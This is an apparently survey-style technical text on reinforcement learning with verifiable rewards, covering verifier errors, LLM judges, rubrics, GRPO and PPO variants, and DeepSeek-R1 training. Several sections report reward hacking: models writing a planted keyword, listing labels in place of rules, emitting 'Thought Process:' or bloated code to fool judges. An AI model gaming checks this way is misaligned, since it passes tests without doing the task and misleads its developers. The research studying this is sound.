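A verifier can err in two directions. It can reject a right answer, for example because the key has "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". It can also accept a wrong one. Write $\rho^-$ for the share of correct answers that it rejects and $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

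$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. If the verifier's errors are random, theory predicts that the model learns more slowly as $J$ shrinks, learns nothing when $J$ is 0, and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

Checkers that match answers by rule mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, the share of right answers accepted falls to between 35% and 58%. What a checker accepts also depends heavily on settings that most users would never look at. Given rewrites mathematically identical to the reference answer, four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of them. Wrongful rejections also make training less effective. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, average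 accuracy reached 54.5% when wrongful rejections were corrected and 51.8% when they were not. Some models learned to work around a faulty checker, and one began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

Rule-based checkers accept wrong answers less often, but they still do sometimes. One checker accepted any answer that differed from the reference by one, as long as the reference was 10,000 or more. If the aim is sound reasoning as well as a right answer, accepting a lucky guess is also an error.

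When the answer is a program, the verifier usually errs by accepting wrong code. A function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for the three inputs tested above, and nonsense for every other input, would earn full reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that this can happen when a verifier runs only tests that the model can see, or treats printed output as proof that the code works. It recommends trying to fool the verifier with faulty answers before training starts. DeepSeek used hidden tests, which are much harder to write code to fit but can still miss errors. When researchers extended the tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the new tests rejected 15% of a base model's samples that the old ones had accepted. On inspection, only about half of the rejected samples were wrong.

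These errors can do surprisingly little damage if they are random. Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, which leaves $J$ at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so this result may reflect the model as much as the noise. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

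Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When any response containing the word "python" earned the reward, the model learned to write the word and stopped solving the problems, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the planted error fired only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude from cases like these that the rate of errors matters less than whether the policy can find one and repeat it. So a checker with a 1% error rate can be worse than one with a 20% rate, and measuring a checker's accuracy before training will not show whether its errors can be exploited. Their evidence comes from a narrow range of models, though, since 44 of the 46 studies they cover that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

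### A checker that models learned to satisfy

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a case in which nobody had planted an error. They showed a model labelled examples, such as trains that go east or west, and asked it for the general rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. The checker applied the model's rule to the examples and tested whether it gave the correct labels.

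A list of each train's direction also gets every label right. Models trained with RLVR often wrote such lists instead of looking for a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues found this shortcut in reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but not in GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which did not have this training. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone would not show that RLVR caused the shortcut.

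More direct evidence comes from a training run in which the checker's reward and a stricter measure of success began to diverge at about step 250. By step 500 the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. True performance levelled off, a milder result than the decline that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats as the signature of reward hacking. The gap stayed near zero when the verifier also tested answers on an altered problem with the same structure, where a real rule should still work but a list should not.

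So a deterministic program with no learned parts can still be a proxy. This one worked as programmed, but its designers had left out the requirement that the rule be general. The problem was easy to fix once somebody noticed it. Ease of repair may be the main practical advantage of rules over reward models, since a person can usually read a rule that fails, find the flaw and fix it.

### Reference answers with a model as judge

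Many questions have a right answer that no simple rule can check, such as a diagnosis or a short explanation. Ball cites Su and colleagues (2025), who found that only 60.3% of mathematical problems, and 45.4% of a more mixed set of questions, had a single numerical answer that rules could check. For other questions, a language model can replace the rule and judge whether the response agrees with the expert's reference answer.

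DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare some responses with the reference answers when selecting examples for R1's second round of supervised fine-tuning. This use is fairly safe because each example is judged only once, so the policy can't learn to exploit the judge's errors through repeated attempts. When the same judge supplies the reward, the policy is optimised against it over thousands of rounds.

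A language model used as a judge also accepts wrong answers, whereas a rule-based checker mostly errs by rejecting correct ones. On the same 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50. Random mistakes would only slow training, but these mistakes are often systematic. Some judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. In a training run by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" with no solution. Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment ten times on competition mathematics, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

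Developers can fix these flaws too. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judge to reject the exploits they had found, which prevented all of the collapses they had seen, but a new search found more exploits. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test for models that carry out tasks with software tools, reports that a model in training filled some actions with increasingly complicated code until the judge accepted them. Adding a check on style stopped this.

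When a model is the judge, the reward is again a learned proxy, even though a person wrote the reference answer. The reference defines what is correct, but the policy is trained on a network's judgment of whether a response matches it. A good reference and a strong judge reduce errors, but they do not restore the property that made RLVR attractive, which was that a policy could score only by getting the answer right. Even with rule-based checks, this was only roughly true.

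Another approach uses no judge and rewards the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that one version ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model used as a judge and 61% for rule-based checks. It still gives too little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

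### Rubrics

For open-ended questions there may be no reference answer at all. Developers then write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. If a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for warning signs and 2 for a sensible next step, a response that gives only the cause and the next step scores 0.7. A rubric can also give points for avoiding a fault. It shows more clearly than a single overall score what the reward is for.

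Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such rewards are in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models not used in training graded the same responses by the same rubrics. Every 25 training iterations, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

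With the weak judge, the share of new credits on medical questions that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. The reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. Typically, the judge gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion or only touched on the right topic. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not grow. A better judge therefore helps a lot, but it costs much more to run.

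The other problem lay in the rubrics, and the strong judge did not solve it. When a panel of models compared medical responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the model from before training on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

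Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being right or for leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it can be bloated or subtly wrong. The policy learned to write longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this mechanism is only correlational, each setting had a single training run, and the panel consists of models that may share a bias toward short answers. Still, the result resembles the lengthening under RLHF closely enough to suggest that a rubric remains a proxy for quality even with a perfectly accurate judge.

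## How a reward on the final answer changes the reasoning before it

The training algorithm has to turn the score for a response into an adjustment for every token, whether the score comes from a verifier, a reward model or a rubric.

### The policy gradient

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. STaR's formula, which is an example of a policy gradient, can therefore be written token by token. For a question $q$ and a response $o$ with tokens $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ and reward $R$, the general form is

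$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} (R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

The new term $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on this question. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes every token of the response more probable, and if it is negative, the update makes them less probable.

The final answer may take up five of a response's 5,000 tokens. The other 4,995 are chain of thought, and they get the same advantage as the answer even though the verifier does not check them.

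STaR's formula had no baseline, so wrong responses contributed nothing to the update. With a baseline, the update also makes wrong responses less probable. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so making some more probable makes others less probable by the same total, and multiplying those changes by a constant still gives an average of zero. A good baseline makes the estimate of that direction less noisy.

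Although every token in a response gets the same advantage, averaging over many responses can distinguish steps that tend to lead to right answers from those that don't. Suppose a model begins half of its solutions to a problem by factoring an equation and half by trying out numbers. Factoring leads to the right answer 40% of the time and trying numbers 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.25. Across many samples, the tokens that begin the factoring approach have an average advantage of +0.15, and those that begin the other approach have −0.15. A phrase that is equally common in right and wrong solutions has an average advantage close to zero. Training can therefore reinforce a useful step without anyone identifying it, though it may need many samples to do so.

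### GRPO step by step

The main algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1, takes it from other responses to the same question:

1. Sample a group of responses to each question.
2. Score each response.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the advantage, which applies to every token in the response.
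5. Update the policy, with a clip that limits how far each token's probability can usefully move and a KL penalty.

For response $i$ with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, steps 3 and 4 are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero.

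| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training pushes the model strongly towards a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group changes nothing, because the mean rises by that amount too. DeepSeek's format reward therefore has no effect once every response in a group has the right format.

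The clip is there because developers reuse samples. *DeepSeek-R1* describes generating 8,192 responses at a time and splitting them into 16 batches, each used for one update. By the last update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Write $\rho_t$ for the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the response was sampled. GRPO maximises, for each token,

$$\min\left(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

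where the clip function replaces any value outside the stated range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the expression stops growing once the token is 20% more probable than it was at sampling. Raising it further earns nothing until the policy writes new responses.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit is much tighter for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 could rise to 1.08, so the limit has no effect on it. A rare token may be the start of a different approach, so the clip slows exploration. In early runs, the responses within some groups became nearly identical. The paper's method, also called DAPO, is a modified GRPO that raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower one at 0.8. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's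 first reinforcement learning stage, which allows an elevenfold increase. DeepSeek reports that a lower value cuts off the updates for many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

The KL penalty has become less important. DeepSeek gave it a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty discouraged sudden changes more than it kept the policy near its starting point. DAPO drops the penalty entirely. Liu and colleagues also drop it, arguing that its purpose is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier is not limited to such a region. Their argument is mostly convincing, though the exploitable checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that a rule can also fail on responses its designers did not expect.

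### Questions that are too easy or too hard

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from the KL penalty, the question then contributes nothing to the update, even though generating the responses took just as much computation.

This makes the choice of problems important. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct response. This falls to 44% at a success rate of 5%, and to 3% at 20%. Likewise, if the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, 85% of groups contain only correct responses. The useful problems are those the policy solves sometimes, and these change as it improves. *DAPO* reports that the number of questions with only correct responses kept rising during training, which left fewer useful questions in each batch.

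DAPO therefore samples extra questions and discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. Adding this change after several others raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that the extra sampling requires more computation. *DAPO* reports, however, that the longest responses usually determine the sampling time anyway, and that its run reached the same accuracy sooner with the filter than without it.

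The filter does not help with problems the policy never solves. For these, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy hints. They first train a copy of the model to split a question into simpler sub-questions, with a reward of 1 if another model solves the original at least once when given those sub-questions. When the main policy's average reward on a question falls below a threshold, it tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt. The policy then learns to imitate its successful solutions without the hint, much as in STaR, where the hint was the correct answer. Some hinted solutions were not rigorous because they ignored cases that the sub-questions had not covered. Chen and colleagues found that imitating them directly hurt performance, so they attached a separate prompt to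 these examples during training.

If the reward includes anything besides correctness, responses can still get different advantages when all of them are right or all are wrong. If all eight responses are wrong but four get a bonus of 0.01 for being short, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. These are the same advantages as if four responses had been correct. *EFRame* (2025) warns that a policy can learn to give short wrong answers in this way, and uses purely right-or-wrong rewards where possible. R1's bonus for keeping to one language could have had a similar effect on questions where the responses were all right or all wrong.

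### PPO and the value model

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which is also the source of GRPO's clip. PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts, from an unfinished response, the reward the finished one will receive.

In principle, this gives each token its own advantage. If the predicted chance of success jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 when the policy writes down a clever substitution, those tokens deserve credit for the jump. A comma that leaves the prediction unchanged deserves none. Write $s_t$ for the text before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ for the prediction, and $r_t$ for the reward at that token, which is zero until the end if only the outcome is rewarded. The usual formula is

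$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta$ is the change in the prediction from one token to the next. At the last token, it is the actual reward minus the last prediction. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later changes. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. At 0.95, a common default, a reward 100 tokens away counts for 0.6% of its size, and one 1,000 tokens away counts for almost nothing. The advantage of an early token then depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

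Those predictions are hard to get right for a reasoning model. As DeepSeek notes, a policy that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote at the start, so a half-written chain of thought is weak evidence of whether the answer will be right. The value model is also usually about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation.

PPO, as commonly used in RLHF, can also limit the length of responses. It subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty tends to grow with length. If the average penalty is 0.0005 per token, a response of 200 tokens loses 0.1 and one of 2,000 tokens loses 1.0, which equals the reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward, usually averaged over the tokens of each response, so a longer response does not automatically receive a larger penalty.

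DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a small model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active at a time. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, but came close to it with $\lambda$ at 1.0. The comparison therefore supports using GRPO because it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning, but provides little evidence that it reaches much higher accuracy. DeepSeek, which had invented GRPO, tested only one model on one task.

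Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance reached a compatible conclusion in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025). They found that ordinary PPO made responses much shorter and less accurate soon after training began. Developers often start the value model as a copy of a reward model, which was trained to score only complete responses and gives unfinished ones low scores. The value model's predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, whatever its quality, so each token seems to improve the response. Early tokens are credited with more of these false gains than late ones, which biases training towards shorter responses.

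Yuan and colleagues first trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy until its predictions were accurate. They also set $\lambda$ to 1.0 when training the value model, so that the final reward reached the early tokens undiminished. The policy could still use a lower $\lambda$. These changes raised PPO's score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0. PPO can evidently work on long chains of thought, but it needs a carefully prepared value model.

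### Why long wrong answers are cheap

GRPO in its common form averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group:

$$J = \frac{L_1 + \cdots + L_G}{G}, \qquad L_i = \frac{\text{sum of the clipped terms in response } i}{|o_i|}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. Liu and colleagues showed that dividing by this number creates a bias, even though it gives every response the same total weight.

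In the earlier group with two correct responses, each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 100 tokens, that is −0.0058 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, it is −0.00058, so the update discourages each token of the longer response only a tenth as much. For correct responses, the bias favours shorter ones, with +0.0173 per token for 100 tokens and +0.00173 for 1,000. Over many updates, the policy learns to write shorter responses when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

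*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and some evidence for it. A related fine-tuning method produced longer responses when it trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when it trained only on correct ones.

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so that each token's weight in the update no longer depends on the length of its response. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters once with ordinary GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, but only the GRPO responses kept growing after the reward began to level off. On the test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers, with no loss of accuracy.

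This makes it harder to interpret R1-Zero's growing response length, which DeepSeek attributes to the model learning to think for longer. Some of that growth could have come from the training formula, but it is uncertain how much, because *DeepSeek-R1* gives the objective for whole responses, without the division by length. Similar growth in runs that used PPO doesn't resolve this, because Liu and colleagues found that all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations they checked divided by response length, although PPO's own formula does not.

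The bias seems to affect length much more than accuracy. DAPO also gives every token equal weight, by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. This change made training more stable but added only one percentage point on AIME. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same pattern of results.

*DAPO* lists the accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME after each successive change:

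| Change, added to those above it | What it does | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores responses cut off at the length limit instead of marking them wrong | 36% |
| Higher upper clip | Lets rare tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Soft length penalty | Lowers the reward gradually as a response nears the limit | 41% |
| Token-level loss | Weights every token in the group equally | 42% |
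| Dynamic sampling | Discards groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. Because the changes came in a fixed order, the table does not show how much each would contribute by itself. Still, the score rose from 30% to 50% with the same basic kind of reward, so results depend heavily on details that published accounts often leave out.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With right-or-wrong rewards, the rarer responses to these questions get larger advantages than responses to questions the policy solves half the time, but the more common responses get smaller ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the advantages as larger without separating the two. If one response in eight is correct, the positive advantages add up to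 2.65, and if four are correct, they add up to 4.0. Without the division, the totals are 0.875 and 2.0. The question with four correct responses has more weight either way, but the division raises the harder question's weight from 44% to 66% of that amount. Extra weight on hard problems might sometimes be useful, so whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants.

### Equal credit for every token

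With either repair, all tokens in a response still share one advantage. If a response contains the key idea but an arithmetic error makes its final answer wrong, the update discourages the idea as much as the error. Averaging over many responses should eventually separate their effects, but with 16 responses per question and thousands of tokens in each, the estimates are noisy.

*FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that giving every token equal credit stops chains of thought from growing beyond a certain length. It cites the team's earlier finding that reinforcement learning left the model's probabilities unchanged at more than 98% of generation steps. If only a few tokens matter, they should get more of the credit.

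FIPO estimates which ones they are without a value model. For each token, it checks whether the tokens that follow have become more or less probable since the policy wrote the response:

$$F_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} \left[\log \pi(o_k \mid q, o_{<k}) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(o_k \mid q, o_{<k})\right]$$

The factor $\gamma$ is set so that a token 32 places later counts half as much. FIPO then multiplies the advantage by a weight, $e^{F_t}$, which is limited to between 1 and 1.2 in the main experiment. If $F_t$ is 0.095, the weight is 1.10 and an advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.90. If $F_t$ is 0.4, the weight would be 1.49, but the limit reduces it to 1.2. Tokens whose continuation has become less probable keep their ordinary advantage. The sum leaves out tokens whose probability has risen by a factor of at least ten. Without this safeguard, a training run broke down at about step 70.

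Ma and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model on the same problems as DAPO. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME settled at 56%, with a peak of 58%, compared with DAPO's 50%. On the 2025 AIME it was 43%, compared with DAPO's 38%. The average chain of thought grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm* describes four phases in this change. The model first wrote empty outlines that ended in a made-up answer, then followed a single line of reasoning and stopped at the first result. DAPO stayed in this second phase. Ma and colleagues' model later checked its results by a different method, and finally recalculated them several times.

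These results are encouraging but do not establish whether better credit assignment caused them. Each AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of six percentage points means solving about two more problems per attempt. FIPO used batches of 1,024 responses per update, twice as many as standard DAPO, because larger batches were more stable. Longer responses may also have raised accuracy by themselves, and they increase the compute needed to train and run the model. The experiments covered only mathematics.

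FIPO's method is also circular, because the changes in probability it measures come from updates that gave every token almost equal credit. A token can get extra weight because its continuation has already been reinforced, even if a different token would have led to the same continuation. FIPO's weights reflect where training is already moving the policy, which may help identify the important steps but does not measure their effect on the answer.

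*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks for the decisive tokens in another way. It trains a model once by reinforcement learning, then trains the base model again, with the first trained version as a guide. In one response out of 16, wherever the new policy gives a high probability to a token that the guide gives a low probability, the method uses the guide's token instead. Training uses such a response only if its final answer is correct, and the guidance stops after 60 steps. The paper reports faster progress and higher accuracy than DAPO, but the method requires a complete earlier training run.

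### Which chains of thought the reward favours

All these algorithms make a chain of thought more probable if it leads to an accepted answer more often than the policy's other attempts at the same question. Whether each step follows from the one before affects training only by changing how often the chain leads to an accepted answer.

Rewarding the final answer is often enough to favour sound reasoning. Suppose half of a policy's chains for a problem are valid and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half contain an error and reach it 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.6, so before any division by the standard deviation, valid chains have an average advantage of +0.3 and flawed chains have one of −0.3. On average, training shifts probability towards the valid chains. But if a shortcut also succeeds 90% of the time, the reward does not favour the valid method over it,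 and if the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time, training favours the shortcut, as with the lists of train directions that Helff and colleagues found.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine how often correct answers come with correct reasoning. The titles *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) differ in emphasis, but both can be right because a reward can encourage good reasoning without guaranteeing it.

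A reward on the final answer does even less to keep the reasoning readable, because a chain of thought can be hard for people to follow and still help the model reach the answer. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain of thought, and its reward, which was for a correct answer in the right format, did not penalize this.

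## Training without supervised reasoning traces: DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to see how much a base model could improve through rewards for its final answers, without worked solutions to imitate. The model was very good at mathematics but a poor assistant. DeepSeek then built R1 for general use by combining the same kind of training with supervised examples and preference rewards.

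### The R1-Zero run

Training began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The template used for every question, printed in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part between its own pair of markers. It does not mention checking, backtracking or trying a second method. DeepSeek kept the template this simple to observe how the model developed without steering the content of its responses.

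Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, 512 in all. Fixed rules scored the responses for accuracy and format, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. Over 10,400 steps, the policy generated about 5.3 million responses. The run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, excluding the far larger cost of training the base model.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 of 30 problems to about 23. When DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%.

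Memorised answers could explain part of such a score, because the base model's training text runs to July 2024, a few months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed text that had ten consecutive words in common with a test question, but acknowledges that this could not catch paraphrases. R1-Zero's result on a Chinese national contest held after the cutoff, where it solved 88.1% of the problems, is better evidence.

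The gains were largest on hard problems. MATH problems are graded from level 1 to 5. At levels 1 to 3, accuracy soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% at level 4, and from about 55% to 90% at level 5. Even at level 5, the model was right more than half the time near the start of training, so there were plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

### Longer responses and the "aha moment"

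R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is fair for most of the curve because the reward had no term for length. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped, which the paper attributes to the new limit. A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer to reward, so the change probably turned some failures into successes immediately and made long attempts more likely to earn a reward afterward.

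DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The count rose five- to sevenfold over the run, though some of this rise may reflect longer responses, which contain more of any common word. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. However, the spikes came at almost the same time as the new length limit, and the paper does not separate the effect of the limit from that of further training.

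The best-known passage in the paper comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions, for $a > 1$, of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

While solving an equation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero squared both sides twice and got $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. It later wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and returned to the original equation. DeepSeek calls this an aha moment for the researchers too, and presents it as a sign that a model needs only the right incentives to develop advanced problem-solving strategies.

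The passage is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The algebra is correct up to the point where the model interrupts itself. The quartic factors into $(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a)$, and the only root that satisfies the original equation is $x = (\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$. When the model starts again, it squares both sides, just as before. Any mistake it noticed must be in the part that DeepSeek cut from the example, and the printed text also stops before the answer. The passage shows the model rechecking its work in a strikingly human tone, but not whether rechecking helped.

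### What "pure" reinforcement learning means

DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's abilities came from pure reinforcement learning, meaning that the base model got no supervised fine-tuning first. R1-Zero had no example chains of thought to imitate and no examples of how to follow instructions.

Factors other than the reward for correct answers also influenced the model's reasoning. The prompt template included an instruction to reason before answering, the model received a format reward for putting its reasoning in the right place, and people chose the questions and the length limits. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

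The format reward was probably the least important of these. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, left it out of a similar experiment and rewarded only correct answers. The base model already formatted its responses correctly much of the time, and it soon did so routinely during training. They did keep a template, though. Unlike DeepSeek's, it ended with the marker that opens the reasoning, so every response began with a chain of thought.

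### R1-Zero's faults

R1-Zero's chains of thought sometimes mixed languages and were hard to read. It then gave the user the final answer without an explanation.

R1-Zero was also bad at following instructions. It scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a response meets explicit requirements, such as summarising a text in fewer than four sentences. The base model scored 58.6, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model trained from the same base, scored 86.1. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of another model, R1-Zero won 24.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 won 70.0%.

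R1-Zero did better than DeepSeek-V3 on programming contest problems, with a Codeforces rating of 1444 against 1134. But on Aider-Polyglot, which requires the model to give its code changes in a set format, it scored 12.2 against DeepSeek-V3's 49.6.

These weaknesses are to be expected when the reward depends only on a correct answer in the right place. However, a model that already follows instructions can apparently keep doing so while it learns to reason at length through RLVR. *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, describes similar training that started from a chat model. That model's score on Mistral's own version of IF-Eval went from 86.8 to 87.4.

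### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's accuracy and correct these faults. The training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand example chains of thought, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. The result is R1-Dev1.
2. Train Dev1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This gives R1-Dev2.
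3. Use the model from the second stage to generate a much larger set of examples, add examples of other tasks, and fine-tune on about 800,000 in total. This gives R1-Dev3.
4. Train Dev3 by reinforcement learning again, now with preference rewards as well as checked answers. This gives R1.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports test results for every stage, including these:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
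|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code changes) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
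| AlpacaEval 2.0 (judged preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
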